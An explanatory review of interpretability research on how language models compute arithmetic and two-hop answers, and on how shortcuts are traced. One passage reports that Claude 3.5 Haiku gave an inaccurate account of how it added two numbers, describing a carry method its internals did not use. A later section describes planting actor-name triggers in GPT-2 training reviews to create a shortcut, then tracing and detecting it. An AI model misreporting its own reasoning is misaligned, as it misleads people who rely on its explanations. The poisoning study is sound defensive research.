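Relevance propagation starts with the score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among each layer's inputs so that the total stays the same. To do this, it treats some parts of the calculation as fixed for the given prompt, including the attention weights and the factors that rescale the stream.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replace the slopes in attribution patching with the resulting coefficients, which still requires two forward passes and one backward pass. They compared the estimates with actual patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 with ordinary slopes and 0.956 with relevance propagation.

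The capped unit shows why this can help. With an input of 2 and an output of 1, the unit in effect multiplies its input by 0.5. Holding that factor fixed gives the right estimate of the change in output, −1, when the input changes from 2 to 0. But when the input changes from 2 to 1, the estimate is −0.5 even though the output stays the same.

If the 2 comes from two paths that each supply 1, each path gets a share of 0.5. The shares add up to the output, but removing either path alone would have no effect. Shares like these divide credit for the output and don't predict the result of an ablation.

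Another drawback of fixing the attention weights is that the analysis measures the information a head passes on, but not its effect on where later heads attend. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads mainly act by changing where the name movers attend.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which internal features contributed to which others on a single prompt. Many researchers take these features from a trained replacement for the MLP blocks rather than from individual neurons, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The replacement represents the same computation with a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Lindsey and colleagues used such a replacement model to trace the Dallas answer.

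The strength of an edge depends on what the first feature adds to the residual stream, how the rest of the model carries it forward, and how strongly the second feature responds to it. The calculation holds the non-linear parts of the model fixed at their values for the prompt, so the contributions can be summed. The complete graph is too large to read, so *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the final logit, then the edges that account for 95% of the remaining effect. Such pruning could remove a long route of many weak edges.

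Training the replacement takes a lot of computation up front, and each graph then takes more time. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a graph for one simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. The replacement also doesn't reproduce the original model exactly, so the graph has to include error terms that nobody can interpret.

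Arora and colleagues avoid the replacement's errors by using the model's own neurons. They linearise only the backward pass used to calculate the contributions, and test the resulting circuits on the original model. Relevance propagation found a circuit of about 200 neurons with almost perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. It needed one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

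They also compared two ways of measuring an edge. One counts all of a neuron's influence on a later neuron, including what passes through the MLP blocks in between, like A's total effect of 3.5. The other counts only the direct influence, like A's direct effect of 1.5. The direct version gave better circuits, with more than 80% faithfulness from about 10% of the candidate edges.

For the Dallas question, the method found 257 important neurons in the chat version of the model. The researchers picked 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. This result is important evidence because a plausible label on a neuron doesn't show that the model uses the neuron that way.

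### Scoring whole paths

Patching an edge can still combine the effects of several paths. Suppose B in the invented model sends 1.2 of its 2.0 directly to the output and 0.8 through a third component, C. Patching the edge from A to B removes all 2.0. Isolating Path Effects (IPE) can separate the two amounts.

To remove a path through components a, b and c, Brunello and colleagues calculate how each component's output would change if it lost only the message arriving along that path:

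Δa = −a's output

Δb = b(input + Δa) − b(input)

Δc = c(input + Δb) − c(input)

They add only the last change to the final stream, so the change in b reaches the output through c alone. They can also replace the path's message with one from a second prompt instead of removing it.

A model has too many paths to test them all, so the search starts at the output and works backwards, extending a partial path only if its effect is above a threshold. This assumes that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. But two continuations with large effects in opposite directions may cancel out, and then the search will miss both. Long paths are also easy to miss if the model spreads their effect over many weak routes, so a search that finds mostly short paths is not strong evidence of a shallow computation.

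On indirect object identification, IPE found 97.5% of the components in the published circuit and 47.6% of its edges. Finding the right components is a weak test, because Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can include most of them and still be unfaithful. Brunello and colleagues also tested IPE on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which scores circuits by how well they reproduce a model's behaviour. The results below are for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5. Higher performance ratios and lower distances from the full model are better.

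| Method | GPT-2: ratio | GPT-2: distance | Qwen-2.5: ratio | Qwen-2.5: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| A version of EAP-IG | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| IPE, path removed | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| IPE, second prompt | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

With a second prompt, IPE was among the best methods on GPT-2 but only a little better than random choice on Qwen-2.5. Brunello and colleagues suspect that it found too few edges in the larger model, which has more layers and far more possible paths. The benchmark converts the paths back into edge scores, so it doesn't directly test whether the individual paths are right.

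*Skill Path* tries to separate the paths for one skill from everything else that affects an answer. For the induction skill, it finds circuits for a full text and two altered versions. One version keeps unrelated background, and the other keeps only the last token, which may be enough for a memorised continuation such as "Bacon" after "Francis". It then selects the paths that often appear for the full text but not for either altered version. Comparing the full text with the last token alone is a direct way to filter out memorised continuations.

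Removing the 325 to 622 paths for a skill from GPT-2 small's circuits stopped the model from producing its original answer in almost every case. Removing 500 random paths had much less effect. This is evidence that the skill paths are necessary for the answer, but they can't reproduce it on their own because they leave out the background and last-token effects.

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduces Unpack, a method that lists complete paths from a single forward pass, without ablation or gradients. It divides each component's contribution among the earlier components that produced it, and repeats this back to the input tokens. Each path has a positive or negative score, and each attention head along it is labelled to show whether the information entered through the query, key or value. Unpack can therefore credit components that change where a head attends.

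In GPT-2 small, Unpack gave "Mary" more credit than any other token in 97% of indirect-object sentences. Versions that followed only the keys did so in at most 21%. High credit for "Mary" could simply reflect the model copying the name from there, so the researchers also measured how much each "John" supported the wrong answer. The first "John" scored 22.2 and the second only 7.3. In similar sentences without a repeated name, a name in the second position scored 23.9 for supporting itself. The difference matches the published circuit, in which the second "John" triggers the heads that suppress that name.

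The method also recovered the main connections between the groups of heads, but only when the researchers specified whether to look at queries, keys or values. Without that, MLP blocks and early heads can build up large scores because so many paths pass through them. In a model whose circuit nobody knows, a large total for long paths could have the same cause. All of Unpack's tests used indirect object identification. Its scores describe how the model computed an answer, so a researcher who wants to know whether the answer depended on a long path would still have to block that path and see whether the answer changes.

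## What has been found inside models doing arithmetic and two-step recall

Researchers have used similar tracing methods on sums and two-hop questions. Unlike choosing between "Mary" and "John", these tasks require calculation or stored facts, and they are closer to what capability evaluations test. In both tasks, models often combine several partial computations into one answer, which makes it hard to say whether they worked out the answer or used a shortcut.

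### Neurons that recognise kinds of sums

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or from memory. They studied four open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. These models receive a number like 226 as a single token rather than as separate digits.

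Activation patching identified the parts of Llama 3 8B that do arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the network turn them into an answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. In each of the later MLP blocks, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high, for a total of 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations.

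Each neuron responds to some pattern in the residual stream and, when active, adds a fixed vector to it. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into five types, according to what makes them active:

- Range: one of the numbers, or the answer, lies in a certain interval.
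- Modulo: one of the numbers, or the answer, leaves a certain remainder, as even numbers do when divided by 2.
- Pattern: one of the numbers, or the answer, has certain digits, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- Identical operands: the two numbers are the same.
- Multi-result: the answer is one of a few unrelated numbers. This type occurs only in division.

To decide whether a neuron followed a rule such as "the answer is between 150 and 180", the researchers compared all the problems that fit the rule with an equal number of problems on which the neuron was most active. For rules about the answer, they also considered how much the neuron supported the right answer. An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule. That figure depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose by judging false matches by hand, and on the long list of rules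 each neuron could match.

A few such rules can single out one number. For 226 − 68, the rules "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8" leave 158, 168 and 178. Of these, only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If each neuron adds a little to the logits of the numbers that fit its rule, 158 gets the largest total increase.

Ablation experiments supported this explanation. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other problems. The model could often still answer because neurons for other rules contributed to the same answer. When the researchers removed neurons for several of the rules that fit a given problem, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy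 close to zero.

Llama 3 8B got 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a lack of them doesn't explain the errors. But those neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or plain memorisation. However, the labels given to neurons describe when they are active, without explaining how the model computes those conditions. For example, a neuron that is active only when the answer lies between 150 and 180 needs information about both numbers, so some of the subtraction has to happen in or before that neuron. Nikankin and colleagues also caution that models that read numbers digit by digit may work differently.

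### The same problem in symbols, words and code

A neuron that helps a model solve "226 − 68 =" might not help when the same subtraction appears in a word problem about apples. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for the neurons that matter most for arithmetic in bare symbols, word problems and Python code, and kept those common to all three formats. They used Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The largest had 784 such neurons for addition.

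The 8B model got 97% of multiplications right when they were written as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems. Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

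They infer that the failures arise because the same neurons are in the wrong state, not because each format has its own circuit. The result is good evidence that the later layers represent answers in much the same way in all three formats. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong, because the copied activations came from a run on the same numbers and so already carried the right answer. Copying them would repair the output even if the fault lay earlier, for example in attention heads that had failed to pick out the right numbers from a story.

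The neurons' roles were also less stable than their positions. On average, only 30.6% of the labelled neurons in the 8B model matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats. This is well above the 5% or less expected by chance, and most of the others matched partly overlapping types. But 190 of the 784 shared addition neurons matched no type.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

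Lindsey and colleagues found a similar combination of partial results when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". To work out what each feature represents, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The attribution graph contained two parallel routes.

One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 contributes to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

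The last-digit step works like the memorised addition table that many people use for one-digit numbers. The model also uses it in text that doesn't look like a sum. The "6 plus 9" feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add a duration to a starting time, and in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 of the journal appeared in 1995, and the model could get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

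The model described a different method when asked how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for this longer conversation showed the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through a separate process.

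### A bag of tricks or a parallel method

This could be called a bag of tricks because neither route can add on its own. One gives only the rough size of the sum and the other only a single digit, and nothing in the graph resembles the addition procedure that schools teach because it always works.

But the two results together can determine the sum exactly. If the estimate is never more than 4 away from the true sum, the nearest number with the right last digit is always correct. For a true sum of 95, an estimate of 92 leads to the right answer because 95 is the nearest number ending in 5, but an estimate of 89 leads to 85. The method is therefore sound for two-digit numbers only if the estimate is precise enough, which an examiner can check by testing all 10,000 sums.

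For longer numbers, an estimate within 4 of the answer takes much more precision, so a model would probably need some way to handle carries. It could work on several columns at once. When two digits add up to 10 or more, their column produces a carry. When they add up to 9, it passes on any carry that arrives from the right, and when they add up to 8 or less, it stops the carry. Two neighbouring columns together also do one of these three things, so columns can be combined in pairs, like the cup moves, and eight columns take three rounds. A model that doesn't work from right to left could therefore still be using an exact method.

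The most informative test would use sums in which one small change alters every digit of the answer. For example, 4,445 + 5,554 is 9,999, but 4,445 + 5,555 is 10,000. A model that handles carries correctly will get both right, while one that adds each column separately will get the first right but may answer 9,990 to the second. Comparing such pairs with sums of the same length that have few carries would help account for ordinary errors. Very long numbers are less useful because even a sound parallel method will fail on them.

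If a model combines an exact last digit with a poor estimate, its wrong answers should often be off by exactly 10.

For Llama 3 8B, the evidence favours the bag of heuristics. At 97% accuracy, the model gives about 2,700 wrong answers to the 90,601 additions with both numbers between 0 and 300, a range where a sound method should work. It also can't have a separate neuron for each sum, because it needs only 3,200 neurons for addition. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the trace of 36 + 59 doesn't show whether the method is sound, because an unreliable method could look the same on a sum that the model gets right.

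### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas question in the same way. The features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features raise the logit of "Austin". The Dallas features also connect to features that promote "Austin" without going through the Texas features.

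The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by pushing groups of features well below their normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming ones, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features instead, the model's answers were no longer capitals. These changes in the model's answers are stronger evidence than the internal changes, some of which had to match the graph because of how the researchers carried out the suppression.

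Lindsey and colleagues tested this most directly by replacing Texas with California inside the model. They ran the Oakland version of the question to find the California features. Then they ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. If it had relied only on the direct link, it should have kept answering "Austin".

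The swap shows that the step through the state can decide the answer, but not how much that step normally contributes. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and some swaps needed stronger activation, especially when the replacement was not a US state. Strong enough activation could override a direct link that also mattered in the normal run. Lindsey and colleagues also present this case as an example of their method working well, and their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

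### Looking for the bridge with Patchscopes

In a much larger study, *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge entity in questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models from the Llama and Pythia families.

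The questions were filtered separately for each model. For example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" was dropped if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" to either of two shortened versions. "The spouse of the performer is" catches popular guesses, and "The spouse of Imagine is" catches direct associations. This removed 10 to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. The filter is looser than the one for SOCRATES, which also relied on a search of training documents.

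Biran and colleagues then compared two groups of questions. In one, the model answered both the two-hop question and its first half correctly. In the other, it answered both halves correctly when asked separately but got the two-hop question wrong.

The researchers used Patchscopes to find out where the bridge appeared. This method decodes a hidden state (the residual stream at one position and layer) by inserting it into another prompt. This second prompt listed Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ended with the placeholder "x". The researchers ran the model on the question, copied the hidden state at "Imagine" from a chosen layer, and substituted it for the state at "x". The model then continued the list. If it named and described John Lennon, they counted him as present at that layer.

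Patchscopes can detect an entity before the logit lens can, because the information doesn't yet have to be in the form of an output token. But the model continues to compute after the insertion, so it might work out who performed "Imagine" during the decoding run from a state that held only the question. The researchers also tried inserting each hidden state at every layer of the second prompt and generated three continuations each time. In a 32-layer model, that gives each state about a hundred chances to produce the right name.

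The table shows the average layer at which each entity first appeared. The bridge columns refer to the end of the first half of the question, such as the word "Imagine", and the answer column refers to the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Layers | Bridge, question answered correctly | Bridge, question answered wrongly | Answer, question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
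| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge appeared before the answer on average, as expected if the model first finds Lennon and then his wife. Patchscopes found the bridge at this position in 46 to 75% of the correctly answered questions. In the rest, the method may have missed it, or the model may have answered without it.

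Biran and colleagues suggest that models often fail because they identify the bridge, here Lennon, too late. Identifying him doesn't help if the remaining layers don't store the fact about his wife. The averages give this explanation only modest support. The bridge appeared later in failed questions in four of the six models, and in one of those four the difference was 0.2 layers.

A second experiment, called back-patching, tests the idea more directly. The researchers took a hidden state from a later layer and put it into an earlier layer at the same position, so the model processed it again with layers it had already used. In 32 to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, at least one choice of layers led to the right answer. This is evidence that the model had the necessary information but not enough suitable layers left to use it. However, a 32-layer model has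 496 possible choices, and a question counted as a success if any one of them worked, so some of the successes may be luck.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute that models generally resolve the steps in order from lower to higher layers. They used Patchscopes to test GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on two-, three- and four-hop questions from the MQuAKE dataset. Here are the average layers at which each entity first appeared in Llama 3 8B when it answered correctly, with the bridges read at the starting item and the answer at the last token.

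| Hops | First bridge | Second bridge | Third bridge | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | – | – | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 7.4 | – | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions the bridge came well before the answer, as Biran and colleagues also found. On four-hop questions the answer came before two of the three bridges. A model that found each item from the previous one couldn't produce this order. Liu, Liu and colleagues call it layer-order inversion and report that it becomes more common as the number of hops grows. The inversion is less clear in GPT-J, where the answer to four-hop questions came, on average, later than all three bridges, although GPT-J got only 42 of these questions right.

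Biran and colleagues had already found a hint of this in *Hopping Too Late*. They also looked for the bridge at the last token, where it appeared later on average than the answer in three of the four Llama models. The averages for the bridge and the answer come from different sets of questions, since Patchscopes found the bridge there much less often than the answer. But they are consistent with the answer sometimes forming at the last token before the bridge appears there.

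Liu, Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, with varying strength, and that later attention blocks pick out the answer. Some of this early recall can be a guess based on the words at the end of the question, made before the model has identified every intermediate item. For example, if a question ends by asking for someone's official language, "English" is a reasonable guess.

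An entity that Patchscopes can decode may still have no effect on the answer, so the researchers also disrupted activations at different positions. In GPT-J, disrupting early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than disrupting the starting item did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the last few tokens mattered much less than the starting item. GPT-J, the weaker model, therefore seems to depend more on shallow shortcuts. An answer's early appearance in Llama 3 is poor evidence that the model relied on it.

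### Facts that a model can recall but not use

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts so that they could control which facts appeared together. The training data contained 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities, each stated on its own, and 273,600 two-hop combinations. The researchers made sure that 5% of the facts appeared only on their own.

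The model first memorised the combinations it saw, and after much more training it could also answer new ones. It could use a held-out fact as the first step but not as the second, even though it knew both facts. In the earlier example, it could start from a fact about Dallas that it had never had to combine with another, but it couldn't get from Dallas to Austin if it had only seen "Texas → Austin" as a separate fact.

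Zhang and colleagues found that the reason lies in how the model's layers split the work. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, and they learn to do this only for facts that appeared as the second fact in training questions. The researchers then made the upper four layers share their parameters with the lower four, so that both halves had access to the same facts. Accuracy on questions with a held-out second fact rose from near chance to 97% when the first fact was ordinary, and to 84% when the first was also held out.

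This supports the explanation that Biran and colleagues gave for failures in larger models, though an eight-layer model trained on invented facts may not be typical. When the experiment used real facts in ordinary language, the shared layers brought accuracy to between 62 and 79% on the same kinds of question. The result also complicates the idea that models have a general ability to combine facts, because the standard model did combine facts it had never seen together, but only if the second fact had appeared as a second step in its training.

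### How often both routes contribute

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often a direct route and a stepwise route contribute to the same answer. The Dallas trace shows that it happens, but it covers only one prompt, chosen because the graph was readable. Large datasets of two-hop questions can't provide the figure because their filters remove the most relevant cases. For example, Biran and colleagues drop a question if the model can answer "Yoko Ono" from "Imagine" alone, although the model might also have gone through John Lennon. These filters help show that stepwise recall exists, but direct routes are unusually weak in the remaining questions.

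Measurements over whole benchmarks are even less informative about how a model produced an answer. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 24 benchmarks by how widely a model spread its attention and how many values in its residual stream were close to zero. The differences in the lower layers depended largely on how the prompts ended, and didn't separate benchmarks that mainly test knowledge from those that mainly test reasoning. The researchers had more success predicting the right option from the model's activations before it answered, and did better on two knowledge tests than on two reasoning tests. They didn't patch or ablate anything, so their results don't show which computation produced an answer.

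They also replaced the right option on a science test with "none of the above", and accuracy dropped sharply in all six models. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option had little effect. They take this as a sign that the models rely on recognising the right option, but a reluctance to choose "none of the above" could also explain both results.

Even with a perfect trace, it might not be possible to classify an answer as either reasoned or recalled. Suppose the direct link from Dallas adds 1.5 to the logit of "Austin", the route through Texas adds 2.0, and the rest of the model favours "Houston" by some amount. The table shows which city has the higher logit when one or both routes are active.

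| Lead of "Houston" without either route | Direct link only | Through Texas only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Austin | Austin | Austin |
| 1.8 | Houston | Austin | Austin |
| 3.0 | Houston | Houston | Austin |

Each route contributes the same amount in every row. In the top row, either route is enough, so blocking one doesn't change the answer. In the middle row, the model needs the route through Texas, and in the bottom row it needs both. A researcher can measure how much each route adds and whether the answer changes without it, but the labels "reasoned" and "recalled" are too coarse to describe the result.

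## Models trained with a known shortcut

Researchers who train a model themselves choose its training data, so they know which shortcuts were available. They can check whether a detection method finds a planted shortcut, and whether it raises a false alarm on a model trained without one. With an ordinary model, they can only compare one detection method with another. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can check how often Claude 3.5 Haiku saw Dallas and Austin together in training. Even researchers who know the data have to test what the model learned because, as Srikanth and Rudinger argued, a model may not use an available shortcut.

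### Sums in a fixed or shuffled order

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on chains of equations like these:

a = 9 − 2, b = a − 3, c = b + 4, c = ?

The models had to answer immediately. All the arithmetic was modulo 23, which means that the count starts again at 0 after 22.

One model was trained only on problems whose equations appeared in the order needed to solve them. It solved every problem of up to five steps, the longest in its training, along with 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. To find out how, the researchers changed the numbers in the first two equations and patched the resulting activations into the original run. Patches at later equations still affected the answer when the change altered the intermediate result, b, but the effect faded from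 the third equation on when b stayed the same. The later steps therefore used b rather than the original numbers.

The researchers also limited how far back each token could attend. Each equation takes six tokens, and the model failed completely with a six-token window. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached the result of the previous equation.

A second model trained on equations in shuffled order got only about 40% of five-step problems right. Its accuracy depended mostly on how many equations subtracted a variable, as in b = 10 − a.

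| Equations that subtract a variable | Five-step problems in order | Five-step problems shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 90% |
| 1 | 20% | 9% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 5% | 2% |
| 4 | 3% | 2% |

A random guess would be right about 4% of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model simply adds the numbers, each with the sign in front of it. In the example, it can compute 9 − 2 − 3 + 4 and get the correct answer, 8, without working out a or b. The order of the equations hardly matters, because the same numbers can be added in any order. But if the second equation is b = 10 − a, the right answer is 7, and this shortcut gives 9 − 2 + 10 + 4 = 21.

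Stringing numbers together can work. The answer is always a sum of the numbers with plus or minus signs, and a number's sign flips once for each later equation that subtracts a variable. A model that tracked these flips would always be right without computing any intermediate result. But tracking them is the parity problem again, which the model trained on shuffled equations mostly failed to learn.

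The model trained on ordered equations handled subtracted variables well, but it may have had a shortcut of its own. The paper points out that this model never had to keep track of variable names, because the variable it needed always came from the equation just before. A model that always used the previous result, without checking the variable's name, would be right on every training problem and wrong on many shuffled ones. Lin and colleagues didn't report testing this model on shuffled problems. Their evidence shows that it calculated step by step, but doesn't show whether it could work out which step came next.

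### The same data with a different architecture

The method a model learns can depend on its architecture as well as its training data. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) compared BERT with ALBERT, a version that uses the same parameters in every layer. In the task, each variable in a chain either equals the one before it or is its opposite, and the clauses stating these relations appear in shuffled order. Both models learned to solve chains of four variables. On the fifth and sixth variables of longer chains, BERT did no better than guessing, while ALBERT was often right.

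In small versions of ALBERT, each clause attended mainly to the one before it, as one would expect if the model repeated the same step. In the later layers of BERT, every clause attended mainly to a single token in the first clause. These patterns fit the difference in accuracy, but Redman and colleagues didn't intervene on them, and they acknowledge they haven't shown that ALBERT runs a loop. Their result agrees with that of Zhang and colleagues, whose eight-layer model combined facts much better after its upper and lower layers shared parameters.

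BERT's first solution also interfered with later learning. When the researchers gradually added new kinds of problem that combined with the old ones, ALBERT ended up performing about as well as if it had trained on the full task from the start, but BERT did not.

### Facts learned separately

For two-hop questions, researchers can rule out a memorised link by inventing the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models on fictional couples. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 couples, the training also included two-hop questions with answers, to teach the models to combine the facts. The test used 243 other couples, whose facts had appeared only separately in training.

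All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the individual facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The researchers could measure the probability of each answer in two of the models, and in both, the right city was no more probable than a city taken from another test question.

Biran and colleagues' explanation, that models find the bridge entity (here Hay) too late to use it, can't account for a complete failure. Balesni and colleagues note that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck. When they trained the first facts into layers 0–12 of Llama 3 8B and the second into layers 12–24, accuracy stayed at chance. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer didn't help either. The model learned to do so only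 for the training questions.

The result changed when the researchers invented only the first fact. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model got about 20% of the two-hop questions right without writing out steps. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so its accuracy on the questions it could have answered was higher than 20%. This is strong evidence that the model combined the facts, because nothing in its training linked the invented people with the answers.

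Models also did better than chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence that they combined the facts, because a model can then learn a direct link from Russ to Showing.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled all the text used to train GPT-2 models from scratch. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and details such as a birthday and an employer. The models were trained on separate facts about everyone. For half the people, the training data also included text that combined two facts, in nine mixtures of formats. An implicit sentence such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" leaves out the friend's name, while an explicit one includes it.

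With the best mixture, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in the exposed half whose questions had not appeared in fine-tuning. For the other half, accuracy was 1 or 2% with every mixture, and it was zero when the researchers counted only cases where the model answered both single-fact questions correctly. With explicit sentences alone, accuracy for the exposed half was also 2%.

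The 76% may reflect little combining of facts. The sentence about Marcus Halloway already gives his friend's birthplace, so a model could have memorised it and learned only to retrieve it when asked. Three-hop accuracy was about 1% even for exposed people, which fits this explanation. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations for particular people instead of a general way to combine facts.

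They conclude that a model can combine facts about someone only if it has seen that person in combined text. This seems to conflict with the Scala result, since Nadia Hassan-Virtanen had never appeared in combined text. But only the first fact was new in that experiment, and the model could have seen Scala and its creator in many combinations. In the experiment with 100,000 people, friends and enemies always came from the same half, so the second fact also concerned someone the model had never seen in combined text. Zhang and colleagues' model also failed when the held-out fact came second. The three studies suggest that exposure to combined text matters most for the second fact, but none tested this in a large model trained from scratch on ordinary text.

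### Actor names in film reviews

Researchers can also plant a shortcut to find which parts of a model carry it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one of two actors' names into about 0.3% of the training reviews. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. They then put these names into test reviews.

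| Test reviews | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Negative | 33% | 70% | 87% |

The table shows how often the model chose the right label. Names associated with the wrong label lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model mislabeled every review with a misleading name. Testing only on reviews with the original actors would not have revealed these errors.

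Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to trace the effect to a few attention heads, which they call label heads, in the last two layers. The first MLP block adds information to the residual stream at the actor's name, and later blocks do so to a lesser extent. The label heads copy this information to the end of the prompt, where it favours one label. The researchers call this a premature decision because the name carries a label before the model has processed the whole review.

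The model makes the decision at an early position in the text but in a late layer of the network. A late answer can still take few steps, as with the copied word "plasma". The shortest of these routes has only two components, the first MLP block and a label head.

To test the circuit, the researchers gave the model reviews with a neutral name and patched in only the circuit's activations from the same reviews with the "bad" actor's name. This reproduced 57% of the actor's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so much of the effect came from outside the circuit. Ablating the label heads reduced the average accuracy drop caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy with the original names by less than one point.

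They also turned the finding into a detection method, Head-based Token Attribution. For each influential head, it multiplies the attention a token receives by how strongly the head's copy of that token would favour one label. They compared it with integrated gradients and with LIME, which changes many words at random and fits a simple model to the results. Because they knew which names were shortcuts, they could measure how well each method's scores separated those names from random ones. Both the new method and LIME did better than integrated gradients. The new method usually left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, and it needed one forward pass instead of LIME's 3,000.

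This comparison somewhat favours the new method, since its designers built it around the mechanism they had just found for the same shortcut. They warn that the method could mislead if a model gathers the meaning of a sentence at the final full stop. It would then attribute the model's output to the full stop, even though the model had used the whole sentence.

### A score for the mechanism

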